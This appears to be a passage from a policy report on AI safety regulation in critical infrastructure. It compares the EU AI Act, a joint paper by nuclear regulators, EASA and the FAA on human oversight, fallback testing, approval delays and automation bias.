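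The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts imbalances on the grid. It accepts that errors could affect the grid's stability but sees no direct link between the system and potential harm. Much of the harm discussed in earlier sections is indirect in this way, because the AI misleads a person or another system into doing something dangerous.

### Who has to oversee the AI, and from when

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, usually the company that developed the AI, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

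Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organization must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Neither article requires anyone to measure how many of the AI's errors the overseers catch.

The 2026 amendment left both articles unchanged but weakened a more general duty to train staff. Organizations previously had to do their best to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

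Providers of AI for the infrastructure uses on the Act's list assess their own compliance. Of the systems on the list, only biometric ones can currently require an outside assessor.

The high-risk duties were due to apply to these infrastructure uses from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The European Union explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

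Even then, the duties won't cover every system. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A private water company could buy a pressure-monitoring AI in 2030 that first went on sale in November 2027, and neither it nor the supplier would have those duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Exempt systems can become riskier even if their design doesn't change, because model drift can make them less accurate.

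### Nuclear regulators want simpler systems around the AI

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out a joint position of the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC). It is neither a set of requirements nor formal guidance, and approval by one regulator would not bind the other two.

The regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without a person. If AI helps engineers design a safety system, a failure could be serious, but the engineers have time to check its work. If AI controls or protects a reactor, there may be no time for a check, so the AI must work properly or sturdier systems must limit the harm when it doesn't. The regulators don't ban such uses, but they say some failures could be so serious that using AI would be very challenging to justify.

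The regulators also say that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. For a fixed model on a narrow task, 299 successful tests can show that it fails less than 1% of the time, but that is of little use to a plant where the failure probability must be below one in 10 million. The regulators therefore expect confidence to come mainly from the design around the AI, such as conventional systems that limit its outputs. They also want the simplest technology suited to the job, which may mean no AI.

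Their warning about maintenance shows how AI can affect safety without controlling anything. Suppose an AI system with no connection to the reactor analyses a nuclear plant's turbine records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine might stop unexpectedly more often, and each stop could force the reactor to shut down. In the accident formula from the previous section, this raises *D*, the number of dangerous demands on the protection system.

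The regulators also see cases where AI is worth its risks. Workers handle some radioactive material through gloves fixed into a sealed box. If AI did this work, it might very occasionally damage the box, but the workers would receive less radiation.

Nuclear regulators have also practised assessing AI. Britain's regulator has examined two applications in a "sandbox", where it can test its regulatory arrangements on a proposed use (ONR's *Artificial intelligence*). Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international exercise in which participants wrote a mock safety case for AI that monitors a nuclear plant in real time. Such exercises can show what evidence is missing, but completing one doesn't mean a system is approved for use.

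### Aviation regulators want evidence about the AI itself

EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, is writing rules for the AI as well as for the system around it. It distinguishes four levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person who decides |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

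In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover levels 1 and 2 and leave generative AI and reinforcement learning for later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, applying the framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) adds that the first proposal leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

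EASA wants more evidence when the risk is higher or people rely more on the AI. A maintenance tool might need no formal qualification if staff fully and independently check everything it produces. If they act on its output unchecked, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. For the outage warnings, this test is better than the Commission's because it depends on how people use a tool as well as on its intended purpose. However, an auditor would have to find out whether staff still do the checks after several years without incidents.

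The FAA's 2024 roadmap likewise proposes starting with lower-risk uses. It also separates AI whose behaviour is fixed before use from AI that keeps learning in service, whose safety would be harder to establish because earlier tests may no longer apply.

There is little evidence of approved uses. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA said that industry was exploring AI to assist pilots and air traffic controllers, but it did not name any system it had approved. The closest precedent is the machine-learned collision-avoidance standard that the FAA describes, but it covers too narrow a task to show whether regulators would accept a language model in a cockpit.

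### Control, proof and fallback

| | May AI control equipment? | Who must show that it is safe? | Must anyone test a fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's advice | Yes, but preferably with a person in the loop | The operator, with information from suppliers | It recommends a fallback but sets no test schedule |
| EU AI Act, infrastructure uses | Yes | The provider, by assessing itself | No explicit duty, though people must be able to stop the AI safely |
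| Nuclear regulators' paper | Yes in principle, but hard to justify where a failure would be severe | The plant's licence holder | No AI-specific rule, but safety must not rest on a single layer |
| EASA's proposed approach | Yes at level 2, under human oversight | The company seeking approval | It wants evidence on override and recovery but sets no test schedule |

The last column is the weakest. Existing safety rules may require tests of conventional backups, but none of these four documents specifies how often a plant should run without its AI to check that the fallback still works. The AI Act's stop button also helps only if the system is safe once the AI has stopped. A waterworks may be able to stop its AI and dose by hand for a day, but a grid operator needs something else to take over immediately during a cascading failure.

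### Do the rules delay safety gains?

Supporters of AI complain that slow approval causes deaths, and some regulators accept part of this argument. EASA says that some AI applications demonstrably improve safety, including in ways that conventional methods could not.

Whether delaying an AI system increases or reduces risk depends on how operators respond to the AI. Suppose a rule delays the AI alarm from the earlier example by 16 months at 1,000 plants. If operators stay watchful when they have the alarm, it would have prevented 0.36 unhandled upsets a year at each plant, so the delay causes about 480 more in total. Two or three of those would get past the shutdown systems. If operators instead come to miss 60% of the upsets that the alarm doesn't flag, the delay prevents about 250 unhandled upsets.

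This complaint applies better to aviation than to European infrastructure. An airline can't fly with an unapproved safety system, and aviation still lacks an agreed way to show that AI is safe. The AI Act requires no official approval for most infrastructure AI, and the Commission would leave many advisory tools outside the high-risk category. Compliance costs could still discourage suppliers, but the duties were postponed by 16 months, and companies can sell AI in the meantime.

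### Do the rules expect too much of people?

Critics on the other side object that rules like these assume people will reliably catch an AI system's errors, although in experiments people miss many of them. Article 14 is open to this objection because an operator can be aware of automation bias and still not know which of a thousand normal-looking outputs is wrong.

The Commission's draft makes the problem worse by treating the grid operator's role as one reason the outage-warning tool isn't high-risk. That classification relies partly on the operator to check the warnings, but it also means Articles 14 and 26 don't apply, so the law doesn't require anyone to make those checks effective.

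Aviation and nuclear regulators are more realistic about human oversight. EASA says placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether people can do what is expected of them in both normal and abnormal operations. The CNSC, ONR and NRC paper warns that an operator who has become complacent is no longer an effective backup. It prefers safeguards that don't depend on the operator noticing a mistake, such as conventional limits on the AI's output.

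Regulators could turn EASA's question into a requirement. They could make a plant run a yearly simulator test with upsets that its AI fails to flag, and set the maximum share that operators may miss. The test would take simulator time, but it would also address the complaint about delay, because a plant whose operators passed would have evidence for using the AI sooner.
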